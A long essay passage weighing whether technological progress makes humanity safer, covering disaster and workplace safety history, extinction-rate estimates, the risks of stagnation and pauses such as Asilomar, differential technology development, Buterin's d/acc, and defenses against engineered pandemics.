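Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, but they argue that slower growth would be safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. They therefore advise people who care only about survival to support safety measures only if these are well targeted and do little harm to progress in general.

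Their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In the model, regulation is one of the main ways of giving up consumption for safety, and growth lowers risk partly by making regulation severe sooner. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which could be read as saying that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and write that their paper offers no reasons for that view.

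Faster, Please! explained the Kuznets curve as wealthy countries investing more in safety and regulation, and added in parentheses that they sometimes do too much. That may be true of many regulations, but somebody who wants both fast growth and light regulation of dangerous technologies can't rely on the curve, because the hazard in this model keeps rising without strict safety measures.

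## Inventions that made life safer, and the limits of that record

Progress writers usually cite history, rather than hazard equations, as evidence that richer and more inventive societies become safer. Crawford, who sees safety as part of progress, argues in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* that preventing electrical fires was as much an advance as electric light itself.

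*What happened to the idea of progress?* (The Roots of Progress, 2022) describes safety as one dimension of progress, like speed or cost. An engineer may have to trade some of one for more of another, but a new technology can improve them all at once. Light bulbs, for example, were brighter than gas lamps and less likely to start a fire.

Calling safety a form of progress is partly a matter of definition, and it doesn't tell a government how long to test a new drug. The historical claim, that life has become much safer and that progress is a large part of the reason, is more useful because we can check it. Some inventions, such as vaccines and seat belts, protect people directly. Wealth pays for sturdy houses and hospitals. Laws and professional habits preserve what people learned from earlier accidents. These three causes usually work together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

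### Storms, floods and droughts

Natural disasters killed over 500,000 people a year on average in the 1920s, just under 100,000 in the 1970s and 45,000 in the 2010s, according to Our World in Data figures cited by the think tank PPI. Because the world's population more than tripled over that period, a person's yearly chance of dying in a disaster fell even further, from about 250 in a million to about 6. Deaths from drought and famine fell most sharply.

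The records are patchy. National Geographic reports that a leading database lists only two heat waves in sub-Saharan Africa between 1900 and 2019. The trend also has exceptions. Deadly floods and storms have become more frequent in Africa, mainly because more people live in flood-prone areas, according to the University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*. But the overall fall in disaster deaths is far too large for gaps in the data to explain.

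Deaths from weather disasters fell even though the disasters did not become rarer. The World Meteorological Organization's *Weather-related disasters increase over past 50 years* (2021) counts five times as many as fifty years earlier, partly because of better reporting. Yet deaths fell from 170 a day in the 1970s and 1980s to 40 a day in the 2010s, which the organization credits to early warnings and disaster management. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, found that death rates from these hazards fell 6.5-fold between the 1980s and 2007–2016, and that richer places are less vulnerable. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of natural disaster deaths with respect to income* (2010), the economist Matthew Kahn found that rich countries have as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths,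 and that democracies and countries with better institutions also lose fewer people.

Bangladesh reduced cyclone deaths while it was still poor. A cyclone in 1970 killed more than 300,000 people there. Two years later the government and the Red Crescent founded a volunteer program to spread warnings and carry out rescues. *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh* reports that later cyclones killed 3,500 people in 2007 and about 20 in 2020. The storms differed in strength and in where they landed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

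Forecasting technology was necessary but not enough. In 1991 a cyclone killed nearly 140,000 people even though the warnings had reached people on the coast. Alam (2026), in *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters*, explains that many people distrusted the warnings, feared robbery if they left home, or had no shelter to go to. Builders had at times abandoned work on the shelters and resumed it after each severe cyclone.

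### Factories

Crawford's strongest example is the American factory. The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally* reports that about 220 of every 100,000 steelworkers died on the job in 1907, compared with 26.3 in 2019. Technology at first made the work more dangerous. The historian Mark Aldrich found that between 1869 and 1927, each extra horsepower per worker was associated with an injury rate up to 3 percent higher.

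People knew about the dangers of industrial work for decades before they did much about them. According to the US Department of Labor, Massachusetts officials warned about unguarded machinery in 1870 and called for detailed laws. In the twelve months to June 1907, 195 people were killed in the steel mills of one Pennsylvania county. Injured workers' only remedy was to sue, and by one estimate just one in eight who sued received anything.

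The reformer Crystal Eastman investigated every work death in that county, and during the 1910s most states passed workers' compensation laws. These laws made employers pay for nearly every injury, whoever was at fault. A company's cost for a death rose from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand. Companies hired safety engineers, who fenced in moving parts, added automatic shutoffs and put railings on walkways. Electric motors also replaced the belts and shafts that had caught workers' arms. Injuries in steel fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939. Some of the improvement in American industry came from shorter hours and lower turnover, but Aldrich estimates that safety work alone cut injury rates by about half between 1926 and 1945.

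Engineers made the machines safer, but mostly after the law had given their employers a reason to pay for it. Many of the early fixes needed no new science. Mill owners could have afforded a railing in 1870, for example. Crawford ends his history with an imaginary debate in which a defender of capitalism admits that the reformers deserve credit. He also points out that workers themselves often resisted safety measures, and that only eleven of more than 50,000 strikes in the building and coal trades in the last two decades of the nineteenth century were directly about safety.

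### Smog and medicines

The invention that reduced smog came long before the law. The engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a catalytic device for cleaning exhaust gases in 1954. According to Crawford, catalytic converters became standard on new American cars only in 1975, after California and the federal government had demanded drastic cuts in emissions. By the early 1980s, emissions of nitrogen oxides had fallen 76 percent from 1960s levels, and emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had fallen 96 percent. The law alone couldn't have achieved this, because carmakers needed years of research to find metals that would survive the heat and contaminants of an exhaust pipe.

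Drug testing followed a similar course. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. Nobody yet knew how to do this well, so government scientists spent two decades working out details such as how many animals to use, which species to test and how long the tests should last.

### Learning from accidents

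In all these cases, many people died or fell ill before anyone solved the problem. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies become safe this way, by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He thought that societies that forbid every trial whose result they can't predict stay exposed to existing hazards. A reader put this argument to Crawford in *Draft for comment*, a discussion of his 2022 essay. Crawford largely agreed but conceded, as Bostrom had argued in 2002, that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. This is a large concession, because the historical record consists almost entirely of mistakes that people recovered from.

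Death rates can also fall while the chance of extinction rises, because they leave out disasters that haven't happened yet. The decline in disaster deaths since the 1920s lowered each person's yearly risk by about one in 4,000. If new technologies had meanwhile created a one in 4,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, people would be no safer overall, but the mortality statistics would be the same. Ord's estimate of existential risk this century works out to about one in 550 a year. Medicine has saved far more people than disaster protection has, so progress may still have made people alive today much safer on balance.

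Learning from accidents may still work where a great disaster has smaller versions. American aviation regulators encourage anonymous reports of safety incidents and go easier on people who report their own violations, so airlines can learn from near misses as well as crashes. People could learn in a similar way from laboratory leaks, false nuclear alarms and moderate epidemics, but they don't always do so. Crawford noted in 2022 that even after Covid, governments neglected the danger of a new pandemic from an unknown pathogen.

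### The natural extinction rate

Technology has its strongest safety record in protecting people from nature, but nature was never likely to wipe out humanity. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the 200,000 years that humans have survived to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. If that risk had been a constant one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so we can be nearly certain that the risk was lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the evidence against that rate is weaker. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, goes back about two million years, which gives tighter limits. For comparison, I applied the same method to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons.

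| Record of survival | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Our species, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Since nuclear weapons, 81 years | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |

The bottom row means that our surviving this long with nuclear weapons is very weak evidence about how dangerous they are. It doesn't mean that the risk is anywhere near one in 35.

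Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might be mere luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if the natural risk had been very high, a species lucky enough to develop science would probably have done so quickly, and would look back on a short history. In their simplest model, allowing for this bias less than doubles the limits. The bias could be severe only if developing science almost inevitably took around 200,000 years, which they find implausible. The risk researcher Seth Baum, cited in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), raises a better objection, that modern civilization may be fragile in ways that bands of hunters were not, so an old hazard could do more damage today.

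Taken at face value, a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year is about one in 8,700 a century. Technology that removed all of it would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by about 0.01 percentage points. Ord estimates the total risk this century at about 17%, nearly all of it man-made. Even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, the man-made risk is more than ten times the natural risk.

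Nuclear weapons show how easily a new danger can exceed the old ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. If even one in a thousand such wars would end in human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, nearly 300 times the limit for natural causes.

### Foresight

Crawford replies that people are getting better at preventing disasters. Early cars had weak brakes and no seat belts, while companies now test self-driving cars extensively, often in simulation. He admits that this improvement may not be fast enough.

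The clearest success against an extinction risk is the search for asteroids. An asteroid at least a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which would make the chance one in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now traced the paths of 95 percent of asteroids that size, without people having to suffer an impact first. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the chance of such an impact in the coming century as one in 120,000. But asteroids are an unusually easy case. Their paths follow known laws and aren't affected by efforts to detect them, and craters and fossils record the effects of earlier impacts. Asteroids are also a natural extinction risk, and natural risk was small to begin with.

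Biologists have noticed dangers in their own research early and tried to prevent them. Before the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, researchers voluntarily paused certain experiments for about eight months while they prepared to agree on safety procedures. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They wanted the work to stop before anyone made such bacteria, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. It is hard to say how much harm these efforts prevented, since nobody knows what the experiments would have done.

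Monitoring for new pathogens resembles the old method because it detects an outbreak only after it has begun. It speeds up the feedback but still depends on it. Faster feedback could be enough to stop a fast and obvious disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also describe an engineered infection that reaches most of humanity before anyone feels ill. Stopping that would be much harder, because monitors would have to recognize a germ they had never seen, in people with no symptoms.

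Foresight also fails when nobody sees the danger, as with X-rays, which people at first had no reason to think harmful. Even when the danger is known, people may carry on. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned early that bacteria could become resistant to it, and doctors overprescribed antibiotics anyway. A voluntary pause works when only a few researchers can do the dangerous work and all of them agree to stop. It does much less against a hostile government or a small group that wants to cause harm, and both may become able to make engineered pathogens.

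Crawford opposes any general slowdown, but he accepts bans that are narrow or temporary. His example of a narrow ban is one on experiments that try to make pathogens more dangerous. Few people in existential-risk studies would object to that ban.

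## Stagnation as a danger of its own

Progress writers fear a halt to all technological progress more than a narrow ban, which leaves the rest of science free to continue. Stagnation here means a halt that lasts for centuries or longer, during which nobody anywhere adds much to what people can do.

People often use "stagnation" more loosely. Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* is about slower growth, which is much less serious. If technology improves by 1 percent a year instead of 2, it takes 70 years to double instead of 35, but it still doubles. A temporary pause ends on some date or when some condition is met. A ban on one technology lets researchers work on others. In a collapse, people lose technology they already had. Economic growth is also a separate matter, because an economy can stop growing while its scientists go on learning, or grow for decades by copying foreign methods.

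Permanent stagnation would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, of the kind he called a "crunch". Five hundred years of stagnation would be "endurable" in his terms, unless humanity went extinct during that time.

### Stopping at a dangerous level

Aschenbrenner discussed that possibility in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, an excerpt from his essay *Securing posterity*. He was answering people, many of them worried about climate change, who think it would be safer to stop growing. He argued that humanity already has the means to destroy itself, so stopping now would leave it in the time of perils, and eventually a nuclear war or an environmental disaster would end it. He concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

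The danger of a halt depends heavily on its length. In the abstract of the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner warns that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year halt reduces humanity's chance of survival by about 1 percent, while a thousand-year halt reduces it by 63 percent. The case against a thousand-year halt therefore gives only weak reason to oppose a ten-year one.

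MacAskill devoted a chapter of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* to stagnation. In the book's endnotes, he calls the danger "purely additive", because people who emerge from a long halt still face every risk that later technology would have brought anyway. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward. A thousand-year halt with an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year would cut that to 24 percent.

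"Purely" is correct only if people learn nothing useful during the halt. They might emerge with wiser governments, but at 0.1 percent a year no amount of wisdom could make up for the delay, because the halt would add 1 to a cumulative risk of only 0.43. At 0.01 percent a year it would add 0.1, and it would be worthwhile if it reduced all later risk by at least 23 percent.

Standing still may also be impossible. A Happier World, a video channel that summarized MacAskill's chapter, says that a world stuck with 1920s technology would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. Collapse wouldn't have been certain, since such a world could have built dams and used less energy. But some technologies become less effective over time. Bacteria keep evolving resistance, so without new antibiotics, the old ones would gradually stop working.

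### Whether the hazard would fall

If nobody invented anything new, the hazard might fall. A reader of Aschenbrenner's draft thought it would drop close to zero, and tried to estimate it from Ord's figures, which put the man-made risk this century at about 19 percent. After removing AI and unforeseen dangers and reducing the share from engineered pandemics, the reader arrived at a risk of between 0.3 and 4 percent per century.

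Trammell, who had supervised the draft, replied that Ord's figure covers the whole century and that most of that risk comes from later developments. He suggested that today's hazard might be only 1 percent per century. He guessed that most of this comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals and an unstable climate, so a halt might lower it to 0.8 percent. His illustrative numbers counter the reader's objection but also weaken Aschenbrenner's warning, because 1 percent per century is only about a tenth of the hazard in the thousand-year example.

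| Constant hazard during the halt | Expected wait for catastrophe | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 4% per century | 2,450 years | 66% | 2% |
| 0.8% per century | 12,450 years | 92% | 45% |
| 0.3% per century | 33,300 years | 97% | 74% |

Humanity's chance of lasting forever is zero in every row, but in the lower rows people have thousands of years to change their minds.

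Another participant suspected that the reader was imagining a world that stopped developing consumer goods but kept working on safety, and agreed that the hazard could then fall to zero. Such a world hasn't fully stagnated, because much safety research is technological progress. But people can also reduce danger with technology they already have. For example, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 12,000 today, mainly because Washington and Moscow chose to dismantle them.

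Politics could also get worse during a halt. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in 2005 that people become less tolerant and less democratic when their living standards stop rising. If he is right, countries in a stagnant world might find it harder to agree on disarmament.

The reader also said that the danger depends on when growth stops. A halt just after the invention of a terrible weapon would be much worse than a halt just before. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might even be better than continued growth if the worst dangers still lie ahead.

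Whether stagnation is better than continued progress depends on what comes after the danger. At a risk of 0.8 percent per century, a stagnant world can expect to last about 12,000 years. Suppose that continued progress leads either to quick extinction or to a safe civilization lasting a million years. If all years count equally, progress is better even with a 2 percent chance of success, which gives an expected 20,000 years. If the safe civilization would last only 10,000 years, stagnation is better even if progress is certain to lead there, unless life there is much better. People who care only about those now alive would find stagnation quite safe, but they would lose the medical advances that Bostrom hopes for.

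### Running out of researchers

Technological progress could stall without anyone deciding to stop it. MacAskill mainly fears that research will keep getting harder while the number of people available to do it shrinks. By his rough estimate, a given amount of research now produces at most a five-hundredth of the progress it did in 1800. To keep technology growing at the same rate, research effort has to quadruple each time the level of technology doubles. Birth rates are falling nearly everywhere. China's may have been 1.3 children per woman in 2020. At that rate, each generation would be less than two-thirds the size of the one before.

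A simple model shows where this could lead. Let technology's growth rate be proportional to research effort divided by A², which gives the quadrupling rule. If technology now grows at a rate g, and research effort shrinks from today at a rate n, technology eventually levels off at

$$A_\infty = A_0\sqrt{1+\frac{2g}{n}}$$

With g at 2 percent and n at 1 percent, it reaches only about 2.2 times today's level. Progress never quite stops, but nearly all of it happens within a few centuries. MacAskill compares this future to a world whose only new technologies come from Switzerland.

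The philosopher Schliesser (2022) objects in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that MacAskill barely considers educating the rest of the world to Swiss standards. By MacAskill's own count, fewer than half of all people live in countries rich enough to contribute much to research. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the ceiling in this model from 2.2 to 3 times today's level. That would be a large gain, but there would still be a ceiling as long as the number of researchers kept shrinking.

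Schliesser also complains that MacAskill treats a growth model as a forecast. Chad Jones, whose work MacAskill relies on, said that his results were not a forecast. Jones noted that groups with high birth rates might become a larger share of the population, or that AI might produce enough ideas to keep growth going. In 2022 MacAskill was far from sure that AI able to replace human researchers would arrive this century. AI already does a growing share of research, so a shortage of researchers now looks much less likely to cause stagnation than it did then.

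In *Will MacAskill*, a conversation with Patel, MacAskill himself gave a good reason to doubt that any halt would be permanent. If only one of thousands of societies grew, he said, it would eventually become the whole economy. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the world's output and grows by 1 percent a year while the others stand still. It will produce half the world's output after about 690 years. So a permanent halt would need either a cause that affects every society or a power strong enough to prevent exceptions. According to the What We Owe The Future notes, some culture can therefore be expected to restart growth eventually, though perhaps only after many thousands of years.

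### How one technology might stop for good

Many people who accept that technological progress as a whole is unlikely to stop still worry that slowing one technology could end its development. Bostrom, for example, warns that a temporary halt to AI could become permanent.

Rules can outlast the reasons for them because people usually never learn that a technology that wasn't developed would have helped them. Officials get blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for delaying something useful. Some groups also learn to profit from the rules. Patel complained to MacAskill that people with no real interest in the environment use environmental reviews to block projects, including some that would help the environment. MacAskill called this "potentially a devastating worry" for institutions meant to protect future generations.

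Skills can disappear as well. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom MacAskill quotes, its small population gradually lost complex tools and stopped fishing. Industrial societies are unlikely to forget so much because they have libraries, but skills that depend on practice, such as a construction crew's, can still be lost.

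How much these dangers matter depends on how long the halt would last. Suppose a pause would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent if it ended on time. If the pause might become permanent and deprive humanity of its whole future, it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 2.4 percent. If it might instead turn into 300 years of general stagnation, with an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, it is worthwhile even if the chance of that is as high as 9 percent. The acceptable chance would be much higher if only one technology stopped and humanity could flourish without it.

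### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that caution stopped. Nuclear plants produced about as much electricity worldwide in 2024 as in 2006, although total electricity use grew enormously. The What We Owe The Future notes describe nuclear power as about as safe as wind and solar per unit of energy, and attribute its standstill almost everywhere outside China to unpopularity and heavy regulation.

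The causes are more disputed than this suggests. American orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for projects that took a decade. Regulation did raise costs, especially when new safety rules forced builders to redo work on half-finished plants. But costs also rose in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power and a single state-owned utility ordered standard designs. South Korea, which kept building similar reactors, reported falling costs.

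Lost skills probably made the slowdown worse. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were among the first that American companies had started building from scratch in more than thirty years. They began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate.

Restarting existing plants has also been slow. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and had restarted 14 of its 54 by the end of 2024. Each reactor had to meet new safety rules before restarting, and local opposition and lawsuits caused further delays.

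MacAskill wrote that he would not bet on a substantial increase in nuclear power "in the coming centuries". That seems too pessimistic, since China has kept building reactors and Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to reopen. Nuclear power is good evidence that a slowdown with several causes can last half a century in rich countries, but weak evidence that a planned pause becomes permanent, because no government had promised to resume building once a particular safety problem was solved.

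### What made Asilomar reversible

The genetic engineers who paused their experiments before the Asilomar conference later resumed them. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had asked researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried mainly that bacteria might acquire new resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from cancer-causing viruses.

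At the conference in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. Some experiments required sealed laboratories, others required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and the most dangerous had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

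This pause was easy to end because the people who had called it wanted to resume their research. They had stopped only some experiments, so laboratories kept their staff and skills, and they had a meeting to decide what should come next. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none, so the later guidelines were not law and the agency could loosen them as evidence came in.

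Elected politicians can also end a pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of residents to study the dangers, and in early 1977 it let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the national ones.

Both pauses ended partly because the evidence was reassuring. If the evidence about a technology stays alarming, a pause ought to continue, so a fixed end date could be as bad as no end date. A pause could instead expire unless an independent body renews it, and the body could renew it only if the technology has failed tests agreed beforehand. Small, well-guarded experiments should continue during the pause if they are safe enough, because they provide the evidence and keep people in practice.

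A long ban on one use of a technology doesn't have to stop research in the rest of the field. According to the What We Owe The Future notes, a scientist who helped clone macaque monkeys said in 2018 that there was no technical barrier to cloning humans. Many countries ban human cloning and nobody is known to have done it, but researchers have continued to clone animals.

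## Speeding some technologies and slowing others

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of everything. It extends the thinking behind narrow bans, such as those on human cloning, to technology as a whole. Many people on both sides accept it. Crawford would ban some research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and longtermists are glad to see vaccines arrive sooner. The two sides still disagree about how often anyone can tell the protective technologies from the dangerous ones, and about what to do with the rest of science.

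### The order of inventions

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper. He thought that a ban on a commercially valuable technology would probably fail, because so many countries and companies could develop it. But people can affect how quickly each technology develops, and sometimes which one comes first. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

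Suppose a new weapon arrives in 2040, a defense against it arrives in 2060, and the hazard rate is 0.3 percent a year in between. The cumulative risk is

$$H = \delta\,(t_{\text{defense}} - t_{\text{weapon}}) = 0.3\% \times 20 = 0.06$$

which means about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If both inventions come five years sooner, the gap is still 20 years and the risk is the same. If only the defense comes five years sooner, or only the weapon comes five years later, the risk falls to about 4.4 percent.

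In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He writes that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the New World, though this assumes the Europeans would have shared them.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which Sandberg co-wrote, developed the idea into advice for governments and research funders. The paper suggests delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do. Substitutes are politically the easiest because people keep the benefit of the technology being replaced,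 in this case electricity.

This approach only works if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Their model case is low-emission energy, which is a fairly easy one because scientists understood the harm from coal decades before solar power became cheap.

Slowing a technology is usually harder than speeding one up. Sandberg reviewed bans on technologies ranging from margarine to blinding lasers and found none that was fully effective. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private, as with encryption software and designer drugs. Restricting research is easier than restricting use, because most scientists work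 openly and depend on grants. Even an imperfect ban can therefore give people more time to develop a defense.

### Defensive acceleration

The best-known recent version comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum. He wrote *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) in response to Andreessen's manifesto, and he shares much of its enthusiasm. He thinks even a ten-year delay to technology in general would be extremely harmful. But he doesn't expect the profit motive alone to lead to the right technologies. Solar panels, for example, became cheap through decades of work by governments and engineers.

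He called his position "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He traces the differential part to effective altruist writings and recommends the 2022 paper by Sandbrink's group for explaining it well. He also argues that people can stay free without a powerful protector where defense is easy, as the Swiss did behind their mountains, but are likely to end up with either a catastrophe or a ruler who promises to prevent one where attack is easy. He therefore wants defenses that work no matter who is in charge, such as secure software, clean indoor air and local energy supplies.

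The proposal has supporters in both camps. The Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism* summarized it for readers worried about AI, and Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined Buterin on the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at an Ethereum conference.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) reviewed the idea's first year. The criticism he found most compelling was that speeding up good technologies takes too long if very powerful AI is only a few years away, so somebody must also slow the dangerous ones. He largely accepted this and offered some ways to slow them, including legal liability, but called these stopgaps until better defenses exist.

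Buterin also addressed who pays for defense. Nielsen had remarked that Buterin's original essay didn't explain how to change markets to favor defense. Many defenses are public goods, which help people whether or not they pay, so companies have little reason to supply them. In Buterin's latest idea, "deep funding", jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some result, because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, people would pay about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. AI models then make the remaining comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. This might divide a budget well, but somebody still has to provide the money.

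### Engineered pandemics

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Buterin noted in 2023 that an order could arrive within five days. Biologists use this service constantly, including to develop vaccines, so slowing it would slow work on defenses against disease. But in 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

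Screening orders for synthetic DNA targets dangerous uses without slowing other work. The supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009, but a buyer can still split an order between companies or find one that doesn't check carefully. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Governments could require every supplier to screen, test them with fake orders, and have them compare records to detect split orders.

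By Sandberg's criteria, screening should work as long as only specialized companies can make long stretches of DNA. It will work less well once laboratories can make them on their own machines, unless those machines also screen. Screening also requires a gatekeeper, which fits poorly with the decentralized part of Buterin's proposal.

The time gained by screening is useful only if better defenses are being developed. Bostrom's list in 2002 included vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors. Buterin adds air filters, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air, cheap rapid tests and wastewater monitoring.

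Several weak defenses can stop an epidemic that none of them could stop alone. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If better ventilation halves that, the number is 1.5 and the epidemic still grows. Now suppose 60 percent of people wear masks and stay home when a detector finds the virus, and that this cuts the infections they cause by 60 percent. The number becomes

$$3 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.96$$

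and the epidemic shrinks. With the masks but not the ventilation, it would be 1.92. Early detection helps as well. If cases double every three days, finding the outbreak 15 days sooner means finding it when it is 32 times smaller.

Each of these defenses needs a different policy. Building codes can require clean air, as they already require fire exits. Governments can promise to buy a vaccine that works, which gives companies a reason to develop one before anybody is ill. Public health agencies will have to pay for wastewater monitoring, because it has few private customers. Clean air is perhaps the best of these investments, since it also prevents ordinary flu, doesn't depend on recognizing the germ, and would be very hard to turn into a weapon.

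### Telling defense from offense

Most technologies are harder to classify than an air filter. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives five examples on which well-informed people disagree. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though seemingly defensive, would make an American first strike more tempting. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, while others regard geoengineering as protection against warming. Nielsen counts vaccines as clearly protective overall, even though they can help an attacker who immunizes his own side before releasing a disease.

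Such judgments can become outdated quickly, as Bostrom's did. In 2002 he thought there was a strong case for developing surveillance technology as vigorously as possible. He also thought it would be good to get superintelligence early, because it could help defend against self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether opinion just follows whichever danger is getting the most attention. Bostrom named the idea and still wanted to hurry the technology he later warned about most, so a government committee will probably make mistakes too.

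Buterin replies that people also disagree about what counts as freedom, and that unclear cases don't refute a principle. This is a good answer for funders, who can stick to the clear cases. It helps less with deciding what to slow down, because a mistake there may block a defensive technology. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different views reassess each technology regularly.

Knowledge also spreads between fields. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He expected military secrecy to last perhaps five years, and any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten. Clancy (2023) responds in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that a few years' delay might be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world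 anyway. In the example of the weapon and its defense, a five-year delay removed a quarter of the cumulative risk.

Ord raises a different difficulty for people who defend progress by saying that they want only the good kinds. Suppose that advancing everything by a year would be worth −1, and that advancing only the protective part would be worth +2. If the effects add up, advancing the rest would be worth −3, which is why Ord thought that such people might have to favor delaying some science. But this argument assumes that progress as a whole is harmful. If advancing everything were worth +5, advancing the rest would be worth +3, and there would be no reason to delay it. So whether science as a whole does more good than harm matters even to people who want to advance only some of it.

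### A year without science

In a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, the economist Matt Clancy tried to answer that question for one danger, engineered pandemics. He compares the world as it is with a world that pauses science for a year. The pause makes people slightly poorer and less healthy later on, but it also delays by a year the time when small groups can make very deadly viruses.

He introduces the model with a parent who could impose such a pause. Let U be the value of a lifetime and d the extra yearly chance of dying once the dangerous period begins. Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, there will be no grandchild either, so the expected loss is 2dU. The benefits of the year of science go to the grandchild, whose life is 0.125 percent better because of higher income and 0.261 percent better because of better health. Science is worth the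 danger if

$$2d\,U < (0.125\% + 0.261\%)\,U, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d < 0.19\%$$

The benefits come late because, by Clancy's estimate, discoveries take about 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person. By contrast, a virus could cross the world in weeks. His full model includes all present and future people and assumes a 2 percent chance each year that AI, a catastrophe or an economic upheaval changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply.

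Clancy estimated the danger using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants argued with one another for months and revised their forecasts. He compared the forecasts of up to 89 superforecasters, who have good records at predicting near-term events, with those of 14 biosecurity experts. He calculated the last two rows of the table from their answers.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
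|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Extra yearly risk of death once the danger begins (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra yearly risk of human extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |

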